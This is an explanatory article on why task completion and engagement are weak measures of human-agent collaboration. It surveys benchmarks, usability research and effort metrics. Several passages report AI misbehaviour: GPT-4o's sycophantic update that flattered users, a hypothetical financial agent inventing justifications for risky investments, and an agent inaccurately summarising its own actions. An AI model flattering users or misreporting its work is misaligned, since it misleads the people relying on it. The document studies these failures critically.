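# Why task completion is a poor measure of human-agent collaboration, and what has been proposed instead

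## What a task-completion score records

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through actions, such as searching a database, running code or editing a document. In human-agent collaboration, a person shares the work with an agent by setting the goal, answering questions, checking drafts and asking for changes. Researchers compare agents mostly by task completion, a score for whether the final output or end state meets a stated goal. Companies also track engagement frequency, which is how often or how long people use a product. Both are countable proxies for a quality nobody can observe directly. Critics argue that neither measures how hard the person had to work or what she understood at the end, and they have proposed other measures, including message counts and tests of the user's knowledge.

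### From a request to a score

A completion benchmark starts with a set of written task descriptions. An agent works on each one, usually with fixed tools and a limit on the number of steps. A checker, normally a script, compares the result with conditions the designers wrote beforehand. The success rate is the average score over all tasks.

Travel planning is a popular test case. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 travel requests and gives agents six tools for searching nearly four million records of flights, distances, restaurants, sights and places to stay. Easy requests are for one person and come with a budget. One of them, reprinted in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), is for a trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach between 13 and 15 March 2022.

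The agent has 30 steps to look things up and write a day-by-day plan. A language model, GPT-4-Turbo, then extracts the transport, meals, sights and lodging from the prose into a structured form, and scripts test that form. Eight rules encode common sense:

- Everything in the plan must exist in the database.
- Nothing essential, such as a bed for the night, may be missing.
- Each day's activities must lie in that day's city.
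- The route between cities must be reasonable.
- No restaurant may appear twice.
- No sight may appear twice.
- The means of transport must not conflict, as flying out and driving one's own car would.
- The stay must meet the lodging's minimum number of nights.

Up to five further rules cover what the request itself states: budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and means of transport. For the Myrtle Beach trip only the budget applies. A plan that passes all nine rules counts as 1, and any other plan counts as 0:

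final pass rate = plans that pass every applicable rule ÷ plans tested

This scoring is strict, but defensible, since a trip with no hotel on the second night is a bad trip however good the restaurants are. When GPT-4-Turbo had to gather its own information, it passed 63.3% of the individual common-sense checks on the 1,000 test requests, but only 2.0% of its plans passed all eight, and 0.6% passed every check in the benchmark. Agents have improved much since then. On the hard requests, *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports a score of 36.8% for a method that divides the planning among several agents, against 2.1% for ReAct, an older method in which a single model alternates between reasoning and acting.

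The Myrtle Beach traveller is invented. Xie and colleagues drew cities and dates at random, and GPT-4 turned them into a request. If a real person had sent it, a pass would not show whether she needed an hour to understand the plan or looked up every booking again because she did not trust it. It also would not show whether she learned why the agent chose that hotel, realised halfway through that she would rather go to the mountains, or threw the plan away.

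Newer checkers cover somewhat more. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, wrote 800 travel tasks, each with a reference answer that scores full marks, so a lower score suggests a fault in the agent rather than an impossible standard. GPT-5.6, the strongest of the 15 models they tested, produced a fully feasible plan on 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks. It most often failed to meet needs that the traveller had not stated, breaking that rule 53.7% of the time and its next-worst rule 13.3% of the time. However, *TREK* checks unstated needs only against a fixed list of facilities for each of 13 traveller types, such as elderly travellers or people with children, and a booking passes if it offers any one facility on the list. Qi and colleagues report efficiency separately from the headline score, reasoning that a correct itinerary remains correct however inefficiently it was produced. They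 measure efficiency by the agent's tool calls and tokens (the short pieces of text in which language models read and write) and do not count the traveller's time.

### Adding a simulated user

The agent receives the whole Myrtle Beach request in one message. In interactive benchmarks, the agent instead learns the request through a conversation with a simulated user, a language model or program that plays the person. In *τ-bench* (2024), a customer-service benchmark by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, the simulated customer works from an instruction that the agent cannot see. The agent talks to this customer, follows a written company policy and uses tools to change records.

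The score still comes from the end state, plus one check on what the agent wrote. According to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the final database must be identical to the single correct outcome, and the agent's messages must contain the required information, which a script checks by string matching. The score is the same whether a customer gets her exchange in six messages or thirty. The successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom support tasks in which, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), the simulated user can also operate tools, much as a customer on the phone to technical support changes settings on her own device.

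Some designers score more than the end state. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores whether the agent was right to plan, ask a question or declare the request impossible, and whether later versions of an itinerary still respect earlier wishes. Four language models also rate each activity from the traveller's point of view, on tiredness, time pressure and other factors. Across 18 models, Chen and colleagues found many itineraries that were feasible but exhausting. These ratings cover only the trip itself, so they don't measure how tiring it was to plan it with the agent.

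### Collaborative Gym

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) introduced an environment in which the person is a working partner, and later studies of effort and cost have drawn on it. The person and the agent share a workspace, such as an editor that holds a travel plan or a notebook of code and results. Either can change the workspace, send a message or wait at any time, without taking turns. The software notifies them when the shared workspace changes, a message arrives, or nothing has happened for a while. Some things stay private, such as the agent's search window.

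The three tasks are planning travel, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing tables of data. In the simulated condition, GPT-4o plays the person and has hidden information about the task; the travel requests and their grader come from TravelPlanner. In the real condition, 99 people contributed 150 sessions through a web application.

Shao and colleagues record whether the pair delivers a result within the step limit (the delivery rate), how good the delivered result is on a scale from 0 to 1, and how satisfied the person was on a scale from 1 to 5. A fourth measure, initiative entropy, describes who steers. A language model marks the messages that direct the work or establish a shared understanding. If the person wrote a share *p* of those messages, then

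H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 when the two steer equally, about 0.47 when one of them writes nine in ten of the steering messages, and 0 when one writes them all.

In simulation, a partner made completion less likely. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered 99% of travel plans alone and 68% in the basic collaborative set-up, although the plans delivered in collaboration scored higher (0.65 against 0.58). Some of that gain may come from harder requests dropping out, since undelivered plans have no quality score. With real people, the delivery rate was 100% on all three tasks because participants kept working until they had a result. Satisfaction still varied in a way the delivery rate didn't show, from 4.06 for data analysis to 3.06 for related work, where people with firm views about the literature often had to instruct the agent step by step.

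### Completion as one part of usability

Researchers in human-computer interaction faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. The international standard ISO 9241-11 divides usability into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. The consultancy Userfocus describes effectiveness as the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals, efficiency as the resources spent in relation to that achievement, and satisfaction as freedom from discomfort and a positive attitude to the system. Task completion covers only part of effectiveness, because the standard is about goals that *users* achieve, and a benchmark such as TravelPlanner has no users.

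*Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) found only weak correlations among the three parts in the raw data of 73 studies, so measuring one is not enough. The correlation was .247 between effectiveness and efficiency, .196 between efficiency and satisfaction, and .164 between effectiveness and satisfaction. Squaring the last figure shows that effectiveness and satisfaction shared less than 3% of their variation. Earlier findings were mixed. Nielsen and Levy found that users preferred the system they performed better with in about three quarters of the cases they reviewed, while Frøkjær and colleagues found no correlation among the three parts.

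Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, then reported much stronger links from 90 industrial usability tests. Task completion correlated at .51 with satisfaction ratings given straight after each task, but only at .24 with ratings given once at the end of the whole test.

The lower figure is probably the better guide for agents, because a long session that ends in one questionnaire resembles the end-of-test case, though all these data are from older software. The gap between the two figures is better explained by when users gave their ratings than by the kind of task. Hornbæk and Law found that task complexity made no difference to their correlations, and their sample included essay writing and code editing, which look more like the work people now hand to agents. The tasks that Sauro and Lewis studied were short and closed, such as filing an expense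 report, and took under three minutes on average.

Researchers also disagree about whether the parts of usability should correlate. The essay *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability* describes a formative model, in which independent elements together make up usability, and a reflective model, in which one underlying quality influences all the elements, so they should correlate. Completion alone is an inadequate measure under both. Under the formative model, it omits satisfaction, which is part of usability. Under the reflective model, even a correlation of .51 leaves about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction unexplained.

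### What the person goes through

*Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a data scientist who asks an agent to analyse a survey and gets back a finished report with charts and hundreds of lines of code. This puts too much demand on the data scientist's limited attention and working memory (their cognitive load), and they miss wrong assumptions.

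Sensemaking means building an understanding of a problem, including what one wants from it, while working on it. Shen and colleagues also describe a client with a first home and a first child who tells an agent how much financial risk to take and receives a full investment plan. After talking to colleagues, the client realises that this self-assessment was wrong. Both cases are illustrations, and Shen and colleagues did not measure load or understanding in them.

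A confused user cannot tell what the agent has done, what it is doing or what to do next. Confusion differs from load, since a person under heavy load can still know all three. In Collaborative Gym, one agent confused its partner by working without reporting its progress and then summarizing its actions incorrectly. Shao and colleagues found communication failures, a broad class that includes such lapses, in 65% of the sessions with real people.

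Much of the effort in any joint task goes into being understood. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called this work grounding, and *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) applies their account of its costs to work with AI. Formulation cost is the effort of putting a message into words, as when the Myrtle Beach traveller writes that she wants somewhere quiet. Reception cost is the effort of reading and interpreting a message, such as the two-page itinerary she receives. Repair cost is the effort of fixing a misunderstanding, as when she finds that the agent has booked a motel far from the beach and has to explain what she meant by "quiet".

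Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs argued in earlier work that partners in conversation try to keep their *joint* effort low, not just their own. An agent can look helpful while increasing that joint effort. If it guesses instead of asking, the conversation starts faster, but the user has to find and repair the wrong guesses later.

### When a proxy is valid

A proxy is valid for a given purpose if it changes when the quality it is meant to measure changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant things change. This must also be true for the people and tasks the conclusions are about. Researchers can check this by comparing the proxy with more direct evidence.

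Seshadri and colleagues tested simulated users on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer, which should not matter, moved the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then replaced the simulated customer with people from four countries. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. The simulation was less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom the average gap between simulated and real success was 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

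Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across τ-bench's 165 tasks and then asked them how it had gone. The participants judged 33% of the passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of the failed runs successful. Either the participants or the score could be wrong in these cases. Participants could not see the database, so they may have believed in a refund that the agent never issued. The scoring script can reject a sound solution because it accepts only one end state, and some of the benchmark's tasks are known to be faulty. These problems less easily explain why passed and failed runs received nearly the same distribution of ratings for efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality.

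## Why completed tasks and frequent use can hide poor collaboration

A person may reject work that a script has passed because the script checks it against the goal that the benchmark's designers wrote down, while the person judges it by her own goal, which may have changed since she made the request. Shen and colleagues base their case against task completion on this difference. They posted their paper in October 2025 and published it in a conference volume in July 2026 under a new title, *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*.

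### What a request leaves out

A person writes a request before seeing any results, so it can include only what she knows and thinks to mention at that point. Shen and colleagues give two reasons why something important is usually missing from the request.

People's goals change as they learn. Someone who asks for a summary of a dataset may have different questions after looking at the first few charts. People also often make a request to serve a larger aim. A tourist who asks for an itinerary wants a sense of what is worth seeing and why, and a student who asks for help with homework wants to understand the material well enough to do the next assignment.

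An agent built to complete tasks treats the request as a full description of what the person needs and works until it has fulfilled the request. Benchmark designers write the checker from the same request. If the request omits something the person needs, the agent leaves it out and the checker doesn't test for it, so the agent can get a perfect score for a result the person cannot use.

Shen and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to define both utility and effort more broadly. Utility should include what the user learns, since a rough early chart that shows she asked the wrong question can be more useful than a polished report. In open-ended work, users need to put in some effort to understand the data or the options and to check the agent's reasoning, but designers often try to minimize that effort or treat the user mainly as someone who answers the agent's questions. Shen and colleagues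 therefore propose tracking how much value the agent adds as the user puts in more effort.

### The five cases

In the data-analysis case, the data scientist is studying a coffee survey in Google Colab, an online notebook for running code, to make decisions for a business. The data scientist cannot see how the agent reached its conclusions and struggles to ask a meaningful follow-up question. They miss wrong assumptions in the finished report and overlook regional differences in coffee preferences and anomalies in prices.

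A checker that looked for a complete report with working code would pass this report. Shen and colleagues want the agent to proceed in small steps, show its assumptions gradually and let the data scientist change direction. That would take more of the data scientist's time at the start, and Shen and colleagues do not test whether it saves time or improves decisions later.

In the financial-advice case, the client, who has a new home and a new child, learns from colleagues that the first self-assessment misjudged both the household's goals and its tolerance for risk. When the client asks for something more cautious, the agent contradicts itself and invents justifications for risky investments. Shen and colleagues fault the agent for accepting the first self-assessment without probing it and for failing to adapt when the client's preferences changed.

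Such requests are often about money. Anthropic, which develops Claude, sorted 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance. Finance was one of four topics that together made up over 75% of them.

The remaining cases are about a tourist, a student and a mathematics professor. The agent gives the tourist a seven-day itinerary for Rome without explaining its choices. The tourist asks a string of questions, gets poor answers, and goes back to planning by hand. The student uses step-by-step answers from a language model to finish a mathematics assignment without really understanding it, and does poorly in later tests. The professor receives many attempted proofs of a new theorem, most of them subtly wrong. One conjecture leads to a useful idea, but the professor decides afterwards that working without the agent would have been faster.

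These five cases illustrate the claim but do not measure it. Four are scenarios from Shen and colleagues, and the fifth is one professor's recollection. The homework case also draws on a separate experiment on learning loss.

In several of the cases, the agent makes mistakes. The Rome agent relies on poor sources, the financial agent invents reasons, and the professor's agent writes false proofs. A strict enough checker would catch these errors, so they do not show that completion scores are flawed in themselves. The proof case is the most dated, because models have become much better at mathematics since 2025. The homework case is the clearest example of the argument, because the student can learn nothing even when every answer is right.

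### Could a better checker fix this?

A benchmark designer might reply that these checkers test for the wrong goal, and that a richer one would capture what is missing. This works well when the request serves a deeper aim that the designer can name. For the student, the designer could replace "correct homework" with a test the student takes alone a week later, so that completing the task means having learned something.

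It also works for preferences that a person already has but does not state. Collaborative Gym gives its simulated user private information about the task, and TREK checks some needs that the traveller never mentions. Both fix the hidden preferences before the agent starts.

Goals that change during the work are harder to handle, because the client's final preference does not exist when the designer writes the checker. The designer could script a change of mind, but would have to decide in advance what the client learns. In the financial-advice case, the client changed their mind because of something they learned from colleagues outside the session. The designer could instead ask the client to judge the plan at the end, but people can misjudge work they cannot fully inspect.

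Even a perfectly specified goal would leave out the user's effort. The mathematics professor knew from the start that a good result was a correct proof. If the agent had eventually produced one, it would have earned full marks, however many hours the professor had spent finding errors in earlier attempts. A richer checker can therefore measure utility better, but evaluators still have to measure effort separately.

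### Tasks that suit full automation

Shen and colleagues concede that some tasks may suit full automation with minimal human supervision, and that task completion is a better measure for these. They do not say how common such tasks are or how to recognise them.

Their argument implies that completion is enough when the request states everything the person wants, they don't need to understand how the agent got the result, and they can check it easily. Converting a list of prices from dollars to pounds meets all three conditions. Whether completion is enough can also depend on who asks for the work. For example, a script only has to work for someone who will run it once and delete it, but a programmer who will maintain it for years also has to understand it.

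Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which a person and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, take turns. It leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. For such fully automated work, a good completion score may be most of what an evaluator needs, although someone may still have to read the code later.

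### Will more capable agents need less collaboration?

A better agent would avoid much of what goes wrong in the five cases. It would revise the financial plan without contradicting itself, explain its choices for Rome, and write correct proofs. Collaboration might then seem like a temporary way to compensate for weak models.

Shen and colleagues accept that better models will narrow the gap between working together and working alone. But they argue that people will still be needed, because real tasks leave things unstated and people cannot put all their requirements into words in advance. They also write that collaboration "consistently outperforms" autonomous agents, but in one of the two collaborative set-ups in their own simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower with a simulated partner (0.450 on average) than alone (0.572).

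The reply therefore depends on a claim about people that the simulation cannot settle. A more capable agent could ask better questions or infer many of a person's preferences from her past bookings and emails. She would then have to say less, but the agent still could not learn a preference she has not yet formed.

Evidence from 2026 shows that people still make many of the important decisions. Anthropic collected Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

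A completion benchmark fixes in advance what counts as done. However, Anthropic's measure does not separate decisions in the opening message from those people make after seeing some results. Someone who states everything at the start and never changes her mind would also make a high share of the planning decisions. A typical session has about four turns, which leaves room for changes of direction, but the 70% figure is better evidence that people choose the goals than that they revise them.

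People with more knowledge of the task hand over more work with each message. Claude typically took about five actions and produced 600 words in response to a novice's message, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, against 28–33% for people at intermediate level or above. To count as verified success, a session had to be judged to have achieved the person's aim and had to include hard evidence, such as passing tests.

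These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the work, among other things, but they do not prove that expertise caused the success. A model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and clear instructions could have raised both ratings. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) examines how these roles changed over time, using blog posts and other material by four prominent early adopters of coding agents, then a 2026 survey of developers. In 2025, the four programmers made the architecture and technology decisions themselves, and agents could draft specifications but had no authority to decide. In the 2026 survey, agents were much more involved, but they still mostly supported the developer, who remained accountable for the result.

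Ververs and colleagues call their work exploratory and do not generalise statistically from the survey. Anthropic's data end in April 2026, before the strongest current models came out. Both sources show that people were still steering in 2026, but not how long this will last, and both cover only software work.

### Long sessions can mean curiosity or trouble

Companies seldom learn whether a task went well, but they can easily count how often people use a product. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Those hours could go into new software or into repairs. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, a change that a count of hours does not measure. Adopting agents does not guarantee a benefit. Ververs and colleagues cite an August 2026 study by the consultancy McKinsey in which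 25% of organisations at least doubled their productivity and 30% became less productive.

Search engines had this problem before AI agents did. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test in which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, randomly split users between two versions and compared what they did. A bug gave one group very poor search results, and that group's distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and its revenue per user by over 30%. People searched again because the first results were bad, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked relevant by comparison. Bing's executives had set growth in its share of searches and in revenue per search as long-term goals, so the bug looked like an improvement by those measures.

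To work out what Bing should measure instead, Kohavi and colleagues split the total into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test fixes the number of users by design, so only sessions per user and queries per session can show an effect. More sessions per user is a good sign, assuming that satisfied people come back. More queries per session often means that people needed several attempts, but fewer can mean that they gave up.

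Suppose two search engines each get 20 queries a month per user. On one, a user has ten sessions of two queries, and on the other, five sessions of four. The first pattern suggests that people find answers quickly and come back, while the second may mean that they have to keep trying.

Kohavi and colleagues recommend reducing queries per session only if users complete their task. The same condition would apply to an agent's message count, because the count is hard to interpret without some measure of success. Completion is the obvious measure, but it has the gaps that Shen and colleagues describe.

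Individual sessions are ambiguous too. *Struggling or Exploring?* (Hassan, White and colleagues, 2014) sampled 3,000 long Bing sessions from March 2013, each with at least three different queries on one topic. Paid judges read the logs and labelled 40% of the sessions as exploring (an open-ended search to learn about several sides of a topic), 36% as struggling (difficulty finding the required information) and 23% as exploring with some struggle. In one struggling session, a user made four queries and five clicks over about 35 minutes, trying to find out whether tax software would work for more than one year.

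Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 different queries and struggling sessions 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. The averages may be similar partly because Hassan and colleagues had excluded short sessions. The wording of the queries was more informative than their number. Explorers moved further from their first query as they went on, while people who struggled stayed close to it.

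Struggling was also different from failing. Fewer than half of the struggling sessions were fully successful, and more than 15% were unsuccessful. A completion score would count a success after a long struggle the same as any other success. Outside judges assigned all these labels by reading the logs, without speaking to the searchers. They agreed reasonably well on whether a searcher was exploring or struggling, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

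In longer collaborations, going back a step can be useful. Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026), in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, warn that efficiency measures may count productive exploration as waste, and that a team that agrees on everything may settle too quickly on a mediocre solution. They picture a collaboration as a path from the centre of a disc to its edge, where distance from the centre represents progress and direction represents the kind of solution.

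Li, Zhu and Narechania deduce from this picture that the smoothness of the process and the quality of the outcome are independent. This follows from the geometry they chose, but they offer no data for it. Hassan and colleagues found that the two were related in search sessions, with exploring sessions succeeding more often than struggling ones. Li, Zhu and Narechania also advise measuring outcome, efficiency and the shape of the path together. This advice does not depend on the disc, and it fits the search evidence better than relying on any single count.

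### Short sessions can mean success or giving up

Search companies used to treat an abandoned query as a sign of dissatisfaction. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) defined an abandoned query as one followed by no click and no further query in the next 24 hours. They pointed out that someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate on the results page and leave satisfied, which they called good abandonment.

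They sampled abandoned Google queries from the United States, Japan and China and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. The share it could have answered ranged from 19.0% for searches on computers in Japan to 54.8% for searches on phones in the United States. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers guessed each person's need from the query and included doubtful cases. Of the queries that an ideal page could have answered, the page Google actually showed clearly or possibly answered 56% on computers and 70% on phones.

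A short conversation with an agent is just as hard to interpret. The person may have got what she needed or gone back to doing the work by hand. Anthropic counted a troubled coding session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. This happened in 19% of troubled sessions with novices and 5–7% of those with everyone else, so the people who leave early may include many of those who most needed help. An abandoned session can look like one in which the agent quickly explained existing code, since both can be short and neither produces new code.

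An answer can also satisfy someone without serving their deeper aim, such as learning. A student who copies a correct solution and closes the window would look like a case of good abandonment, because the student got what they asked for.

This ambiguity matters for Shen and colleagues' own proposal. They want agents to sustain longer interactions when a task needs them, and they treat it as a critical failure when people leave because of poor responses or misunderstandings. Evaluators therefore have to find out why a person left. Otherwise, an agent that answers fully in its first message could score worse than one that keeps the person talking.

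### Thumbs-up ratings and return visits as targets

Companies can avoid some of this guesswork by asking users for feedback, for example with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began to withdraw it within days. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, a tendency known as sycophancy.

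OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this addition, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

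OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop it from releasing a sycophantic version of GPT‑4o. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Those A/B tests draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model on the basis of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

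OpenAI changed several things at once and described its assessment as early, so nobody can say how much of the problem came from the ratings. Whatever the cause, users in the A/B test approved of a version that the company soon judged to be bad for them. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings may therefore be more useful for finding bad responses than for confirming good ones, especially when users cannot easily tell whether agreement is deserved.

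OpenAI and Anthropic have since rejected time spent as a measure of success. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. In January 2026, as OpenAI prepared to test advertisements, its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on return visits. OpenAI pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains why Claude will not carry advertisements. It questions whether how often people return, or how long they stay, is a good measure of usefulness, and suggests that the most useful conversation may be a short one. Both companies were also promoting their business models. OpenAI was reassuring users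 before it introduced advertisements, and Anthropic was setting itself apart from products that have them.

Daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of ChatGPT's success, according to a summary of a *New York Times* investigation by the news site The Decoder. The site also reports that in October 2025 OpenAI wanted to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal does not contradict the promise about time spent, since a person who opens ChatGPT for one minute counts as active that day.

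Kohavi and colleagues also preferred return visits to query counts, assuming that satisfied people come back more often. That is reasonable for a search engine, because a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor in seconds. It is less certain for a chatbot that some people treat as a friend. *The New York Times* identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and frequent visits from someone in such a crisis would be a warning sign. The assumption is also weak for agents used at work, where a programmer may return every morning because her employer chose the tool or because yesterday's code stopped working.

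## Counting turns, tokens and interventions as user effort

A session log records how many messages a person sent, how much text they read and wrote, how long the session took and how often they stepped in, but not how hard they thought. These measures make up the interaction cost, the countable part of user effort. Counting them is easier than deciding how much a repeated question or an extra minute should weigh against a better result, a problem researchers were already working on for spoken dialogue systems in the 1990s.

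### Success minus cost

Two systems that gave out Italian train times dealt with misheard words differently. Agent A confirmed details with yes-or-no questions. Agent B put its guess into the next question, so a caller who had said Torino might be asked about leaving from Merano and have to correct it. Agent A completed more transactions, but its conversations were about twice as long. The comparison could not establish whether Agent A's higher completion rate mattered more than Agent B's shorter conversations.

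Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed using callers' own ratings to decide. Their score for a conversation is

performance = α · N(κ) − [w₁ · N(c₁) + w₂ · N(c₂) + …]

The first part, κ (kappa), measures task success. For a train enquiry, the evaluator lists the four details that the two sides have to exchange (departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time), checks how many they got right, and corrects for chance:

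κ = (share right − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

In an example with invented data, Agent A gets 79.5% of the details right where chance would give 7.9%, so its κ is 0.78. Agent B gets 59% right, for a κ of 0.56.

Each *c* is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs. N puts success and costs on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, a call with 23 utterances gets a value of −0.83. The weights α and *w* then show how much each factor matters.

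To find the weights, the evaluator asks callers how satisfied they were and runs a linear regression, which finds the combination of success and costs that best predicts the answers. With invented ratings from 16 callers, Walker and colleagues arrived at

performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

Repairs therefore weighed about twice as much as success. The total number of utterances dropped out because it nearly duplicated the repair count. Agent B averaged 0.44 and Agent A −0.44, even though Agent B got fewer details right. With so few callers, the difference was not statistically significant.

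Once the weights are known, an evaluator can predict satisfaction from logs without asking anyone. But the weights depend on what the callers liked. A student who wants the homework finished might rate a tutor lower for every explanation, and the regression would give explanations a negative weight. Walker and colleagues also warned against carrying weights over to other tasks, and noted that κ is the same whether the caller gets a slow local train or an express.

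The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests of PARADISE on three working systems, for email, voice dialling and train times. It could predict users' ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE mainly as a reference point for newer methods. Its basic form, success minus weighted cost, is still in use.

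### How long a person can look away

Measures of user effort in dialogue are based on the assumption that the person is present throughout. Someone who hands an agent a long job may do something else while it runs, and their effort then depends on how often the agent needs them to come back. Robotics researchers had measures for this two decades ago.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), define neglect tolerance as the time a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is the time a person needs to instruct it again. Two further measures follow from these:

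attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect tolerance)

fan-out = 1 ÷ attention demand

If a programmer spends two minutes instructing a coding agent, which then works acceptably for eight, the attention demand is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2, and the programmer has 80% of the time free. The fan-out is 5, so one person could in theory run five such agents at once. Driving a car has an attention demand close to 1, because the driver can hardly look away.

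A designer can improve these numbers without helping the user. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect tolerance goes up. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might run alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take more time than they save.

Neglect tolerance also depends on the person. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first measured it by placing simulated robots at random points and timing them until they got stuck. These times were much longer than those in real use, because people redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and gave short, safe commands to robots they did not trust. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives a new one. A programmer who checks on the coding agent after three minutes instead of eight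 has a higher attention demand with the same agent.

Talamadupula, Srivastava and Kephart (2017), in *Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions*, applied these measures to office and household tasks. They judged, without measuring, that travel booking has low neglect tolerance, high interaction time and high attention demand. They also argued that no value is good or bad in itself. For example, a doctor planning a treatment may want an agent that checks in often rather than one with a high neglect tolerance.

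### Human steps and interventions

On a website, the simplest way to measure user effort is to count how many of the clicks the person makes and how many the agent makes. In *CowPilot*, a browser extension by Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025), the agent proposes each step, such as clicking a button, and shows it for up to five seconds. If the person does nothing, the agent carries it out. The person can also reject the step, take over for as long as they like, and then hand control back.

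CowPilot records five numbers besides task success: the agent's steps, the person's steps, the total, the number of times the person took over, and the share of tasks in which the agent made the final step. Three of the researchers tried it on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites:

| Who did the task | Success | Human steps | Total steps | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
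| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.48 | 0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.93 | 9.93 | – |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 1.14 | 7.50 | 0.73 |
| Person with Llama 8B | 81% | 4.15 | 8.92 | 1.15 |

With GPT-4o, the person took only 15.2% of the steps. The smaller Llama model needed nearly four times as many human steps, but the number of interventions rose by only about half, since one intervention can be a single click or a long series of steps. An evaluator who counted only interventions would have missed most of the difference. An intervention also doesn't always indicate an agent error, because the person may have changed their mind.

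Neither count includes supervision. In an average task with GPT-4o, the person had to watch more than six steps by the agent and judge within five seconds whether each was right. CowPilot counts none of this as human effort. The users were three of CowPilot's designers, who knew what the agent was likely to get wrong, so a newcomer would probably have to watch more closely.

### Counting only the excess

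A raw count of turns would penalise an agent for being given a harder task, since planning three errands and a trip to the airport takes more questions than booking a ride home. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the number of turns a competent human would have needed. The benchmark contains 58 ride-hailing tasks in Chinese, in which an agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools to search for places, estimate fares and book cars.

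To set the reference, people played the agent's part on each task with the same simulated user. The median number of tool calls and of messages to the user became the floor for that task, and only what an agent uses above the floor counts against it:

score = success × 0.88^(extra tool calls) × 0.78^(extra turns)

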